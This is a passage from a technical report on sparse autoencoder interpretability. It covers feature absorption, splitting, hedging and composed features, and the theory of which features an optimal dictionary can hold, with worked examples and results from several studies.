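Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some they trained themselves on two other models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones. Both trends make sense. A wider SAE has more latents available for narrow concepts such as single words, and each of these latents could absorb something. In a sparser SAE, using one latent instead of two has a larger benefit.

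Zhang and colleagues measured 36 SAEs at layer 12 with their probe-based version. In TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents, between 22% and 32% of correctly classified tokens were absorbed at an L0 of 20 to 40. No TopK SAE with an L0 of 160 or more exceeded 2.4%. Their simpler count, together with other measurements on the same latents, suggests what happens in between:

| TopK SAE | Tokens where only a narrower latent fires | How often the main latent fires when a narrower one does | Letters for which the main latent fires on at least half the tokens | F1 of the main latent |
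|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 latents, L0 40 | 2% | 65% | 1.0 | 0.68 |
| 65,000 latents, L0 40 | 35% | 41% | 0.3 | 0.39 |
| 65,000 latents, L0 160 | 4% | 91% | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| 65,000 latents, L0 640 | 0% | 99% | 8.9 | 0.19 |

The first two rows differ only in width, and the last three only in L0. At an L0 of 640, absorption disappears, but the "main latent" for a letter typically fires on most tokens of about nine different letters, which makes it nearly useless for detecting that letter. A low absorption rate can therefore come from a latent that fires too broadly.

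A low absorption rate can also come from having no latent for the concept. ReLU SAEs never exceeded 7.8% absorption in the same tests, but in those with an L0 below about 50, the main latents fired on only 9% to 70% of the letter's tokens, and no other latent represented the letter on the tokens they missed. An absorption rate is therefore hard to interpret without the main latent's precision and recall.

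### Misses with other causes

A latent may fail to fire on an input where it seems it should for reasons other than absorption. For each letter, Zhang and colleagues took the most specific latent that still fired on most tokens starting with that letter. Across all their SAEs, only 19% of the tokens these latents missed were absorbed. Many of the rest were not English. For example, the latent for M missed Indonesian verbs with the prefix *meN-*. The probe classified 243 of these verbs correctly, but only 6 were absorbed. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the model represents the first letter of these words only weakly.

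Something similar seems to be true outside spelling. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines latents that become inactive when someone makes a prompt more specific, for instance by adding an adjective. Although this resembles absorption, in which a specific latent takes over from a general one, absorption is probably not the main cause, because the trends were much the same in Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce it.

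Zhang and colleagues also dispute the usual account, in which a child absorbs its parent. They found 7,067 absorbing latents, none of which fired mainly on inputs that activated the parent's latent. This partly follows from the definition of absorption, since the parent's latent is inactive where the absorbing one takes over. Their better evidence is that about half of the tokens that activated the absorbing latents did not start with the relevant letter.

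In one SAE, for example, the main latent for "starts with S" missed 682 test tokens, of which 486 were absorbed, 306 of them by a single latent. That latent fires on the letters "st" anywhere in a token, including "isStatic" and "RestController", and only 56% of the tokens it fires on start with S. "Starts with S" and "contains st" overlap, but neither implies the other. Strict nesting is the easiest case to derive, but real SAEs seem to absorb one concept into another on much looser overlaps. Checking only pairs where one concept implies the other will therefore miss many cases of absorption.

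### Splitting

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) recounts an early case of splitting that Bricken and colleagues described in 2023. A narrow SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A wider SAE had three: one responded to letters in base64 strings, one to digits in those strings, and one to base64 strings that encoded ordinary text.

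Chanin and colleagues found a simpler case in a layer 0 SAE from Gemma Scope. Two latents matched the probe for L: latent 7112 fired on tokens that start with a lower-case "l", and latent 7657 on tokens that start with a capital "L".

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal model that distinguishes splitting from absorption. In an ideal split, the narrow latents all have the broad latent's direction and divide its inputs without overlap, so their activations add up to exactly those of the broad latent. In absorption, the general latent is inactive on inputs where both features occur, and another latent carries the contributions of both. This absorbing latent has a different direction, so adding its activations to those of the general latent does not recover the original.

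The same model explains why splits are easy to overlook when comparing two SAEs. The similarity between a broad latent's activations and those of one fragment is the square root of the fragment's share of the broad latent's total squared activation. If a latent splits into ten equal parts, each part has a similarity of 0.32 with the original, and someone looking for the original's closest match in the wider SAE could easily conclude that the concept has disappeared.

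Chanin and colleagues measured splitting with k-sparse probes. For the letter L, the F1 score rose by about 0.08 when they added a second latent, and by less than 0.01 with each latent after that. For N, it hardly changed as they added latents. They counted a jump of more than 0.03 as a split, and found more splits in sparser SAEs.

Absorption gives a different curve because the missed tokens are spread over many latents. In a TopK SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, Zhang and colleagues found about 79 absorbing latents per letter, and it took 26 of them to account for half of the absorbed tokens. Most fired on a word or word stem, often together with its translations ("love", "Liebe", "amor"). Adding any one of these latents to a probe recovers only around 1% of the missed tokens, so the curve doesn't jump.

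The following checks on the missed inputs separate the main possibilities:

| What happens on the inputs that the main latent misses | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A linear probe fails on them too | The model represents the concept weakly there, or not at all |
| The probe succeeds, and one or two other latents with a simple description cover most of them | Splitting |
| The probe succeeds, and many narrow latents each cover a few and add some of the probe's direction | Absorption |
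| The probe succeeds, but no active latent adds the probe's direction | The SAE has left the concept out of its reconstruction of these inputs |

Real cases are rarely as tidy as a split into upper and lower case. Zhang and colleagues took the latent for each letter in an SAE with 4,000 latents and looked for its fragments in one with 65,000. A typical letter had 579 fragments, which together covered 75% of the original latent's tokens. Nearly two fragments were active at once on each token they covered.

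### Whether any width gives basic units

Leask and colleagues tested whether widening an SAE, which can split its latents further, would eventually yield the model's basic features. They argue that no width yields a *canonical* set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into others).

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests for completeness using eight SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. The method, called stitching, inserts latents from wider SAEs into narrower ones. Some inserted latents improved the reconstruction, so they added information that the narrower SAE lacked. Others made it worse because the narrower SAE already had latents for the same information, which was then counted twice. Replacing the narrower SAE's latents with their wider counterparts, instead of adding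 to them, removed the problem.

Leask and colleagues counted a latent in a wider SAE as new if its cosine similarity to every decoder column of the narrower one was below 0.7. By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest SAE were new relative to the narrowest. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and the narrowest SAE's reconstruction error was considerably higher on inputs where this latent was active. So a narrow SAE leaves out some features entirely, rather than just representing them more coarsely than a wide one does.

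Some wide latents also resembled *several* narrow ones, which suggests that they are combinations. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A narrow SAE could use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and two would be active on any coloured shape. An SAE with nine latents could use one for each combination, such as "blue square", and only one would be active. The reduction is the same as in absorption, from 2 to 1.41, but here colour and shape can be independent. Given enough latents, training can favour combining features that co-occur no more often than chance.

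To test whether such combinations can be split into their parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a *meta-SAE*, on the decoder columns of a first one with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them for each column. It split the column for "Einstein" into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. That last part looks very much like a result of absorption, which would put a first-letter direction inside a latent for a name. When a language model was given descriptions of the parts and asked to pick the matching latent from five options, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

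The evidence that narrow SAEs are incomplete rests on measured reconstruction errors and is stronger than the evidence that the latents of wide SAEs aren't atomic. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder columns, so much of what makes each latent distinctive remained unexplained. It was also trained for sparsity, so its parts could themselves be combinations. The work covered only two fairly small models. Still, nothing in the work suggests that a particular width would give the right units, and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

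### When splitting is harmless and why absorption is not

Chanin and colleagues do not regard a split like the one for L as a problem. Each part follows a clear rule, and together the parts cover the concept. Depending on the task, separate latents for upper and lower case may even be more useful than one. A split does harm when someone mistakes one part for the whole. For example, monitoring only latent 7657 would miss every lower-case word, but a k-sparse probe or a few lower-case test words would expose the mistake.

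The rule for an absorbed latent would be something like "starts with S, except for 'short' and some other words", and the exceptions depend on which narrower latents that particular SAE learned. Researchers usually interpret a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. Those inputs may all fit the rule, so they don't reveal the exceptions. To find the exceptions, researchers need a list of inputs on which the latent *should* fire, which is easy to produce for first letters but hard for deception. A latent that responds to many kinds of lie could be inactive on the kinds common enough to have their own latents.

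In an online discussion of the work, a reader asked why absorption should count as pathological. The reader suggested that the latent might mean "starts with E and is not 'elephant'", and that the label "starts with E" was wrong. Chanin and colleagues replied that absorption makes SAEs harder to use whatever the latents are called, especially for tracing how a model produces an answer. They also described it as measurement error in the SAE, since the probe still detects the "starts with S" direction in words where the corresponding latent is inactive. A sufficiently detailed label would be accurate, but with dozens of absorbing latents per letter, nobody could write it without first finding the exceptions.

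### Recovering an absorbed concept

One can also fairly object that absorption destroys no information. The reconstruction in the worked example is perfect, and latent 1085 supplied the S direction for "short". The practical question is how much one needs to know to recover the concept from the other latents.

With the parent's direction *p* in hand, the answer is simple. One multiplies each active latent's strength by the amount of *p* in its decoder column and adds up the results:

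$$\sum_i z_i\,(d_i \cdot p)$$

This sum is 1 on *p* alone. On *p* + *c* it is √2 × 1/√2, which is also 1, so the sum recovers the absorbed cases. But it is just the projection of the SAE's whole reconstruction onto *p* (leaving out the constant bias). Anyone who knows *p* could do the same with the model's original activation, which also contains whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. For detecting a concept, full recovery therefore amounts to using a linear probe, which needs labelled examples and inherits any confounders in them.

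Another option is to project the activation onto the main latent's decoder column instead of its encoder row. In the worked example, the encoder row is *p* − *c* but the column is still exactly *p*, so the projection is 1 in both cases. This requires no labels beyond those used to identify the latent. In a real model, other features overlap with the column and will add noise, and if the column is a mixture, the reading will also be a mixture.

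In TopK SAEs, some of the signal also remains in the encoder's values before all but the *k* largest are set to zero. Zhang and colleagues looked at tokens where a narrower latent fired and the main one did not. With *k* at 20, the main latent's value was still positive on 85% to 96% of these tokens, compared with 2% to 12% for a random latent. But lowering the cut-off slightly would not make the main latent fire, because with *k* at 80 or more it typically ranked between 500th and 2,900th.

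One could also keep the SAE unchanged and use the absorbing latents as additional detectors. The S latent misses 682 tokens, and adding the "st" latent would recover 306 of them. But precision would suffer, because 44% of the tokens that activate the "st" latent do not start with S. The remaining absorbed tokens are also spread over other latents.

Finding absorbing latents without labels is an unsolved problem. In the worked example, each latent's encoder row and decoder column have a cosine similarity of only 0.71, whereas it would be 1 if the two features were cleanly separated. Chanin and colleagues suggest that such a mismatch could help detect absorption, though it can have other causes. *Looking for feature absorption automatically* describes another approach that should work in theory, but reports that it does not work in practice.

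Changing a model's behaviour is harder than detecting a concept, because every latent that carries part of the concept has to change. In one experiment, Chanin and colleagues tried to make the model give the wrong first letter by setting the correct letter's latent to zero and activating a different letter's latent. This often worked in the best SAEs, but the averages hid large differences between words. Some switched completely and others were unaffected, as one would expect if other latents were still supplying the correct letter. Tracing a computation is harder for the same reason. A diagram of how the model spells words that start with E should need one unit for "starts with E", but with absorption it also needs units for "Europe", "elephant" and every other latent that carries part of that concept.

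## Recognising merged features

Absorption requires a latent for the narrower concept. An SAE with too few latents may not have one, and minimising squared reconstruction error then favours adding some of the missing concept's direction to a latent that mainly represents something else. Researchers call this kind of merging *feature hedging*.

### Why one latent mixes two features

Suppose an SAE has a single latent, and its inputs contain two features with perpendicular directions, *f*₁ and *f*₂, each at strength 1 when present. Of the inputs, 30% contain *f*₁ alone, 10% contain both, and the rest contain neither. The SAE has no biases, is trained without an L1 penalty, and uses the same unit vector *u* for its encoder and decoder, so it reconstructs each activation as its projection onto *u*.

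The obvious choice is *u* = *f*₁. It makes no error on *f*₁ alone and misses *f*₂ completely on the other 10%, for an average squared error of 0.100. But the best direction is the top eigenvector of the matrix

$$E[hh^\top] = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal entries show how often each feature is present, and the other two show how often both are present together. The top eigenvector, (0.957, 0.290), lies about 17 degrees from *f*₁ and has a cosine similarity of 0.29 with *f*₂.

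| Input | Share of inputs | Squared error with *u* = *f*₁ | Squared error with the best *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f*₁ alone | 30% | 0 | 0.084 |
| *f*₁ and *f*₂ | 10% | 1 | 0.445 |
| Neither | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.100 | 0.070 |

The mixture makes a small error on many inputs and more than halves a large error on a few. Squaring weights large errors so heavily that the mixture has the lower average squared error. Without squaring, the average error would be 0.100 for *f*₁ and 0.154 for the mixture, and *f*₁ would remain the best direction as long as the two features appeared together less than about 0.71 times as often as *f*₁ appeared alone.

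Squared error has no such safe range. *Feature hedging*, the 2025 work that introduced the term, solves the nested case exactly and shows that the latent matches the parent only if the child never appears.

Steering a model with this latent adds 0.29 of *f*₂ for every 0.96 of *f*₁. Yet the latent would pass many checks. For example, in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) counts a feature as matched if some latent has a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with it, and this latent's similarity with *f*₁ is 0.957.

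### Which correlations cause mixing

The calculation above left out the decoder bias, a constant that the SAE adds to every reconstruction, so it acts like a latent that is always on. Without this bias, the SAE would mix even independent features, because they also sometimes appear together.

*Feature Hedging: Correlated Features Break Narrow Sparse Autoencoders* reports experiments that trained single-latent SAEs with a bias on two features in a 50-dimensional space. The first feature was present on 25% of inputs, and the second feature's dependence on the first varied between experiments.

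| Relation | *f*₂ present when *f*₁ is | *f*₂ present when *f*₁ is not | What the latent learned | Does a stronger L1 penalty help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | *f*₁ | Not needed |
| Nested | 20% | 0% | *f*₁ plus some *f*₂ | No |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | *f*₁ plus slightly less *f*₂ | Yes, if the correlation is weak enough |
| Anti-correlated | 10% | 20% | *f*₁ minus some *f*₂ | No |

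A simplified version of the problem explains the signs. Suppose the latent indicated only whether *f*₁ was present. The best bias would supply the average amount of *f*₂ on inputs without *f*₁. On inputs with *f*₁, the latent would add or subtract the difference between that average and the average on those inputs. The difference is zero for independent features, positive in the next two rows and negative in the last. In the independent experiment, the bias learned *f*₂ at a strength of 0.2, which is exactly how often *f*₂ fired. The latent represented only *f*₁, but every reconstruction included a bit of *f*₂, even though 80% of inputs had none.

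A real latent also responds to *f*₂ itself, so the amounts differ from those in this simplified account. In the nested case, the latent contained about a quarter as much *f*₂ as *f*₁, and the eigenvector calculation gives 0.24 for these frequencies.

The L1 penalty discourages mixing only when the mixing makes the latent fire more often. A positively correlated *f*₂ sometimes appears alone, and a latent with some *f*₂ in its encoder row can fire on those inputs, which increases the penalty. A nested *f*₂ never appears alone, so mixing it in causes no extra firings. With anti-correlated features, the encoder row contains a negative amount of *f*₂, which makes the latent less likely to fire.

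With a second latent, the SAE recovered both features in correlated and anti-correlated pairs, even at an L1 penalty too low to stop a single latent from mixing them. Once *f*₂ has its own latent, mixing *f*₂ into *f*₁'s latent no longer reduces the reconstruction error. Nested pairs are the exception, because a second latent makes absorption possible.

An SAE with enough latents can still merge features if too few latents can be active at once. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* tests this with a BatchTopK SAE with 20 latents and 20 features, about five of which were present on a typical input. One feature was positively correlated with all the others. With an L0 of 5, the SAE recovered every feature. With an L0 of 4, it mixed the correlated feature into all the other latents. The mixed latents gave a squared error of 0.42, compared with 0.53 for the correct latents limited to four at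 a time. As in the two-feature example, mixing features reduced the error, but here the shortage was of active latents.

Real SAEs lack latents for many features at once. When the researchers who studied hedging trained an SAE with five latents on 20 randomly correlated features, each latent mainly tracked one feature but also contained small parts of the others. Together, these parts can produce a higher reading than the main feature does. Suppose a latent has a cosine similarity of 0.25 with each of four companion features, which leaves 0.87 for its main feature. An input with all four companions but not the main feature then gives a reading of 1.0, compared with 0.87 for the main feature alone.

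### Measuring hedging in language models

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, but adding latents to an SAE should have different effects under hedging and absorption. In hedging, an old latent contains part of a feature that the SAE had no room to represent separately. If a new latent takes over that feature, the old latent's decoder column should lose that part. In absorption, the parent latent's encoder row should turn away from the new latent, while its decoder column stays the same.

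*Feature hedging* describes a test on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The SAE started with 64 latents and grew in steps of 64 to 512. The researchers trained every width on the same 600 million tokens. Between 40% and 50% of the change in the old decoder columns lay in the space spanned by the new ones, compared with about 2% for a space spanned by 64 random latents. The share fell as the SAE grew.

The random baseline is rather easy to beat because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Both the new latents and any changes to the old ones are likely to lie in those high-variance directions, with or without hedging. A fairer comparison would use random directions drawn from the subspace where activations vary most. Still, the gap between 2% and 40% is large, and it appears where absorption predicts no change.

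The researchers later turned this test into a metric, the *hedging degree*. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, trained it further, and measured how much the original decoder columns changed within the space spanned by the new ones. They applied the metric to SAEs with between 128 and 65,536 latents, trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Hedging was worse in narrower SAEs, but none had a hedging degree of zero.

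These values are useful mainly for comparing SAEs with one another. In an SAE with 8,192 latents, the hedging degree kept rising until about 250 latents had been added, so a figure based on 64 understates the total hedging. Each measurement also requires more training, which takes a lot of compute. It describes the whole SAE, so someone who has found a promising latent for deception can't use it to tell what else that latent contains.

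In one case study of the metric, researchers added a single latent to a trained SAE, and the new latent came to fire on CSS stylesheets in HTML code. The old latent whose decoder column lost the most of the new direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute used mostly for linking stylesheets. Because "rel" can also link other things, the two concepts are nearly nested, and the old latent had apparently contained some of the stylesheet direction in addition to its own. The example is easy to interpret, but the researchers chose it because it had the largest change, so it is weak evidence about a typical latent.

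Another attempt to remove hedging, *snap loss*, trains with the squared error first and then switches to the unsquared error, which can have its minimum at the true parent. It gave clean latents in the two-feature experiments and worked fairly well with 20 features, but stopped working when the correlated features fired more often. It also failed for a parent that never appeared without at least one of its 14 children, which may be common in language (every noun is some particular noun).

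In SAEs trained on a language model, snap loss made no visible difference to reconstruction or to scores on SAEBench, the set of SAE tests described earlier. The researchers concluded that hedging in real SAEs is probably either very large or too small to notice. Either would explain the result, because snap loss fails when there is a lot of hedging and has nothing to fix when there is little.

The decoder bias looked like a simpler measure because it also picks up features that have no latent. Its length shrank as the Gemma SAE grew to about 2,000 to 4,000 latents, then increased as the SAE grew further. The researchers have only a guess about why.

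### Telling merging from absorption

Both distortions leave a latent with more than one feature's direction in its decoder column, and papers don't always distinguish them. *AbsTopK* (2025), for example, describes absorption as correlated features merged into one latent. Plascencia uses "merge" for a latent that represents the joint direction of a parent and child, which this report calls absorption. Checking which distortion a source describes is worthwhile because their causes and remedies differ.

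| | Merging (hedging) | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Squared reconstruction error | Pressure to use few latents |
| Width | Too few latents for the features, and worse in narrower SAEs | Enough latents for both features, and worse in wider SAEs |
| Encoder and decoder | The same latent has some of the second feature in both, in similar amounts | The general latent's encoder row excludes the specific feature but its decoder column is clean, while the specific latent's decoder column includes the general feature |
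| Correlation required | Any, positive or negative | Clearest with nesting, though looser overlaps seem to be enough in real SAEs |
| Effect of adding a latent for the second feature | The old latent's decoder column loses that feature | The old latent's encoder row turns away from that feature |

As the third row shows, the similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder is a poor test for hedging. *HiPACE* (2026) scores hedging as 1 minus the absolute cosine similarity between a latent's encoder row and decoder column. The latents it examined in Pythia-160M, a small language model, had an average similarity of 0.94, and it concluded that hedging did not explain its results. But hedging changes the encoder and decoder in much the same way. In the two-feature example they are identical, so the mixed latent would score zero, the same as a latent with no hedging. The latents in the earlier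 absorption example had a similarity of 0.71 and would score 0.29. A low score is therefore some evidence against absorption but almost none against hedging.

Hedging and absorption can affect the same latent. With nested features, hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent latent's encoder row and absorption subtracts some, so the two can partly cancel. Researchers have used this to tune the losses of Matryoshka SAEs, which train several widths at once.

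The signatures in the table come mostly from experiments with at most 20 features, and they may be less clear in larger problems. Plascencia used 256 features in 64 dimensions and trained SAEs with 128, 256 or 512 latents using the classic L1 loss. When no features were nested, about eight were present at a time. None of the 3,500 runs recovered all the features, and none produced a latent that met the criterion for a merge of two. The results were similar even when every feature belonged to a nested pair.

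The outcome was more diffuse than either distortion. In the 200 runs that followed the planned procedure exactly, reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the median feature's best-matching latent typically had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7. The proportion of latents active on an input was 10 to 28 times the proportion of features present. Plascencia tried training for twice as long in one setting, and it made no difference. SAEs with TopK or other newer designs might do better, but the result is a good reason not to assume a latent is clean just because it isn't a neat mixture of two features.

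### Features that always appear together

Extra latents can help separate two features only if the features differ somewhere in the data. Suppose *f*₁ and *f*₂ always appear together at equal strength, on 10% of inputs. Every entry of the matrix is then 0.1, and the best direction lies exactly halfway between the features. A single latent in that direction reconstructs everything perfectly, so adding a second cannot improve the reconstruction, and reconstruction alone cannot separate the two features.

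Two features that always occur together can still be distinguished if their strengths vary independently. The activations then fill the wedge between the two feature directions, and the edges of the wedge are *f*₁ and *f*₂. A few inputs with only one of the features can also help. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that even highly correlated features can keep separate latents in an optimal dictionary if the data include suitable exceptions.

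Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem by accident in an early experiment, reported in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. They tested whether SAEs learn combinations like the "blue square" of the previous section instead of the separate features. They used two pairs of features, which we can think of as two colours and two shapes. Every input had one colour and one shape, chosen independently. A small network compressed the four features into two dimensions, with the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of the other. The SAEs then had to recover the four directions from the network's activations.

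The SAEs mostly learned the diagonals, which are combinations such as "red plus circle". In the first version, where the colour and shape always had equal strengths, only one of five SAEs found any true features. When the strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned the combinations even more cleanly.

A reader pointed out that the first dataset lay entirely on the diagonals. Nothing in the activations identified the original axes, so learning the diagonals was arguably a success. Anders and colleagues agreed that the dataset's features were not the ones they had intended.

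In the second version, which is better evidence, the activations fill a square. The average total strength of the active latents is 1.00 if the latents point along the true features and 0.94 if they point along the diagonals, so the L1 penalty favours the combinations. The SAE has a latent for every feature, so composed features are a different problem from hedging.

In a third version, 75% of inputs had only a colour or only a shape. SAEs found the true features more often, but still not reliably. By the same calculation, the true features now have the lower penalty (0.63 against 0.77), so the failures probably came from training getting stuck. The setting is also very small, and readers mentioned an earlier experiment with many more features, where SAEs did recover them. The idea of composed features has held up better than this demonstration. In a comment on *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*,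 its author reports that SAEs with more latents than there are true features also learn combinations such as "red triangle", alongside "red" and "triangle".

### How much hedging explains

SAE latents tend to do worse than supervised methods at detecting concepts and at steering. *Feature hedging* proposes that hedging partly explains this, and its researchers later wrote that they suspect it is a core reason.

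Hedging is probably widespread. It requires only that an SAE has fewer latents than the model has features, and that some of the missing features are correlated with those the SAE represents. Both conditions almost certainly hold for SAEs trained on language models. The decoder columns also changed in the predicted direction as the SAE grew, at every width the researchers tested.

The evidence that hedging *causes* the poor results is much weaker. The growth experiments measure how far latents move, not how much worse they were as detectors before moving. A latent with a small amount of one companion mixed in can still rank inputs almost perfectly, so the damage depends on how many companions there are and how large their shares are, neither of which can be inferred from the hedging degree. The most direct test would be to remove hedging and see whether the scores improve. Snap loss was an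 attempt at this, and the scores did not change.

Several other explanations would produce the same results. Absorption also lowers a latent's score as a detector and gets worse as SAEs get wider, so hedging and absorption could both be present, in different SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, find that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0, which mixes correlated features however many latents there are. The mechanism is similar to hedging, but the remedy is to allow more latents to be active at once rather than adding latents. A linear probe also has labels for the concept it is tested on, so it would have an advantage even over an SAE that mixed no features.

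SAEs with Matryoshka losses tuned to balance hedging against absorption did better on several benchmarks than SAEs that minimised either one alone. This indirect evidence makes it plausible that hedging contributes to the weak results, but how much it contributes is unknown.

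## Working out which features an optimal dictionary can hold

In the examples so far, absorption, splitting and hedging lower the training loss, so training an SAE for longer would not remove them. Several researchers have tried to work out in general which features a dictionary can contain when its loss is as low as possible. Their results explain many of the distortions described above, but trained SAEs do not always reach the optimum the theory predicts.

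### When the data determine a dictionary

Mathematicians studied dictionary learning long before SAEs existed. Cohen and Gillis (2019), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, state the problem in terms of matrices. Each column of a matrix *M* is one observation (here, an activation). The task is to find a dictionary *D* with *r* columns, and a matrix *B* with at most *k* non-zero entries per column, such that *M* ≈ *DB*. The dictionary is *identifiable* if there is only one solution, apart from reordering or rescaling the columns of *D*.

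The classical results that Levine summarises require that each input contain few features and that the combinations of features be well spread. To see why, suppose that every input contains two features at varying strengths. Inputs with A and B lie in one plane, and inputs with A and C lie in another. The two planes meet in a line along the direction of A. The same method finds the direction of any feature that appears with enough different other features.

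It fails if A and B always appear together. Inputs with A, B and C then share a whole plane with inputs that contain A, B and D, and nothing in the overlap picks out A or B. (If strengths cannot be negative and vary independently, the edges of the region that the inputs fill can still reveal the two directions, as in the previous section.)

Nesting causes half of this problem. "Dog" sometimes appears without "Labrador", so the data determine its direction. "Labrador" never appears without "dog", so the data determine only the plane that contains both. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, express the remaining freedom as an identity. For a parent direction *p* at strength $z_p$ and a child direction *c* at strength $z_c$,

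$$z_p\,p + z_c\,c = (z_p + t z_c)\,p + z_c\,(c - t p)$$

for any number *t*. Every value of *t* that keeps the strengths from going negative gives a dictionary that reconstructs the data perfectly. With *t* = 0 it contains the true directions. With *t* = −1 the child's latent points along *p* + *c* and the parent's latent loses strength whenever the child is present, which is absorption. The data do not favour either version, so the choice depends on the loss.

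### Dorrell's condition

Dorrell worked out which dictionaries are optimal under the L1 loss. To isolate the effect of the loss, Dorrell left out the encoder and assumed that every input gets the best possible latent strengths. Dorrell then looked for local minima, meaning dictionaries that no small change can improve.

Take two latents, A and B, whose decoder columns are at an angle θ. Consider only the inputs on which A is inactive, and let $b_{min}$ and $b_{max}$ be the lowest and highest strengths of B on those inputs. Let $\bar b$ be B's average strength over all inputs. For two latents, Dorrell's condition reduces to

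$$1 - \frac{b_{max}}{\bar b} \;\le\; \cos\theta \;\le\; 1 - \frac{b_{min}}{\bar b}$$

and the same must hold with A and B exchanged. With more latents, the cosines between A and all the others form a list, or a point in a space with many dimensions. This point must lie inside the convex hull (the smallest region without dents) of the points that the other latents' rescaled strengths reach while A is inactive.

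The reason is that strengths can't be negative. The L1 penalty would fall if A fired a little less whenever B is active, with B's column making up the difference. But if B sometimes fires while A is inactive, A's strength would have to drop below zero on those inputs. The only linear way to avoid this is to raise A's strength on every input, which increases the penalty. If B never fires without A, this problem doesn't arise.

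The earlier example of 1,000 inputs, with A on 200 and B on 50, shows what the condition allows when both features have strength 1:

| Relation | B's strength while A is inactive | Cosines allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 or 1 | Any |
| Positively correlated | 0 or 1 | Any |
| Exclusive | 0 or 1 | Any |
| Nested (B only within A) | Always 0 | Exactly 1 |
| Nested, after absorption | 0 or 1.41 | Any |

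In the first three rows the lower limit is 1 − 1/0.05 = −19, which every cosine exceeds. The calculation depends on whether B covers its usual range of strengths while A is inactive, not on the correlation between the features. Features that often appear together can therefore keep separate latents, as long as B sometimes appears without A across that range.

A nested pair passes only if the two directions are identical, in which case they are one feature. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both a "dog" latent that fires on all dogs and a "Labrador" latent that fires on some of them. Splitting avoids this by replacing "dog" with one latent per breed, which makes the latents mutually exclusive. Absorption keeps a "dog" latent but restricts it to dogs not covered by a breed latent. Dorrell regards absorption as a kind of splitting in which one category is "none of the others". Mutually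 exclusive latents always pass if their directions are perpendicular, and they pass with any directions if all of them are inactive on at least half of the inputs.

The condition is easy to satisfy for a rare feature. If the directions are perpendicular, $b_{max}$ only has to reach the average strength, which is 0.05 in the example, so a single example with a weak "Labrador" feature and no "dog" feature would be enough. Yet Chanin and colleagues found partial absorption even when 5% of the child feature's appearances came without the parent.

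These findings are compatible because the condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the child's column tilts towards the parent by an amount δ, as in the earlier calculation of absorption. On inputs with both features, the penalty falls roughly in proportion to δ. On inputs with only the child, the squared error rises with δ², which is much smaller for small δ. Some tilt therefore always lowers the total loss, and the tilt can be larger when these child-only exceptions are rarer. With exceptions at 5%, a λ of about 0.04 is enough to reduce the parent's latent to 0.67 on joint inputs, the value that Chanin and colleagues observed.

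### Features without a latent

Dorrell derives a similar condition for features that the dictionary leaves out. Suppose a missing feature has strength 1 and appears on a share *q* of inputs. If it sometimes appears while A is inactive, the dictionary can leave it out as long as the cosine between its direction and A's column lies between −λ/*q* and λ/(1 − *q*). (Dorrell's λ is half the weight of the L1 penalty.) With λ and *q* both at 0.05, the lower limit is −1, the lowest possible cosine, so an independent feature can be left out unless its cosine with A's column exceeds 0.053.

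If the missing feature is nested in A, the range shrinks to its upper end and no longer includes a perpendicular direction. A dictionary with a "dog" latent but no "Labrador" latent must then mix some of the Labrador direction into "dog", as in hedging, however different the two directions are. A larger λ widens the range for features that sometimes appear alone, but not for nested ones. This fits the finding that a stronger penalty helps with some correlated pairs but never with nested ones.

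Looser hierarchies fall in between. In Dorrell's example, "yellow" is strong only in "daytime" and weak otherwise. The dictionary can leave "yellow" out if its direction is perpendicular to "daytime", but not if the two directions point away from each other.

### Why splitting continues with width

The same loss explains why wider SAEs keep splitting their latents. As in the earlier example of the blue square, one latent that points straight at an input gives a lower loss than two that reconstruct it together. As long as an SAE has spare latents, it can lower the loss by using one for each input that currently needs several.

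Inputs can share a latent if they lie on the same ray from the decoder bias, and inputs within a distance λ of the bias need no latent. Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on points arranged in a flat cross, and only four were active, one for each arm. Activations from a language model point in far more than four directions, so the splitting has no natural stopping point. The proof that splitting approaches the best possible solution requires *N*(*N* + 1)/2 latents for *N* inputs, or about 500,000 for 1,000 inputs, so it describes a limit that no practical SAE reaches.

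The argument gives an exact answer along a single dimension, where a variable active on less than half of the inputs gets one latent and a denser one gets two latents with opposite directions. Dorrell uses this to explain why other researchers found such opposing pairs among the most frequently active latents in SAEs for Gemma 2. The pairs disappeared when SAEs could use negative strengths.

### A test on GPT-2

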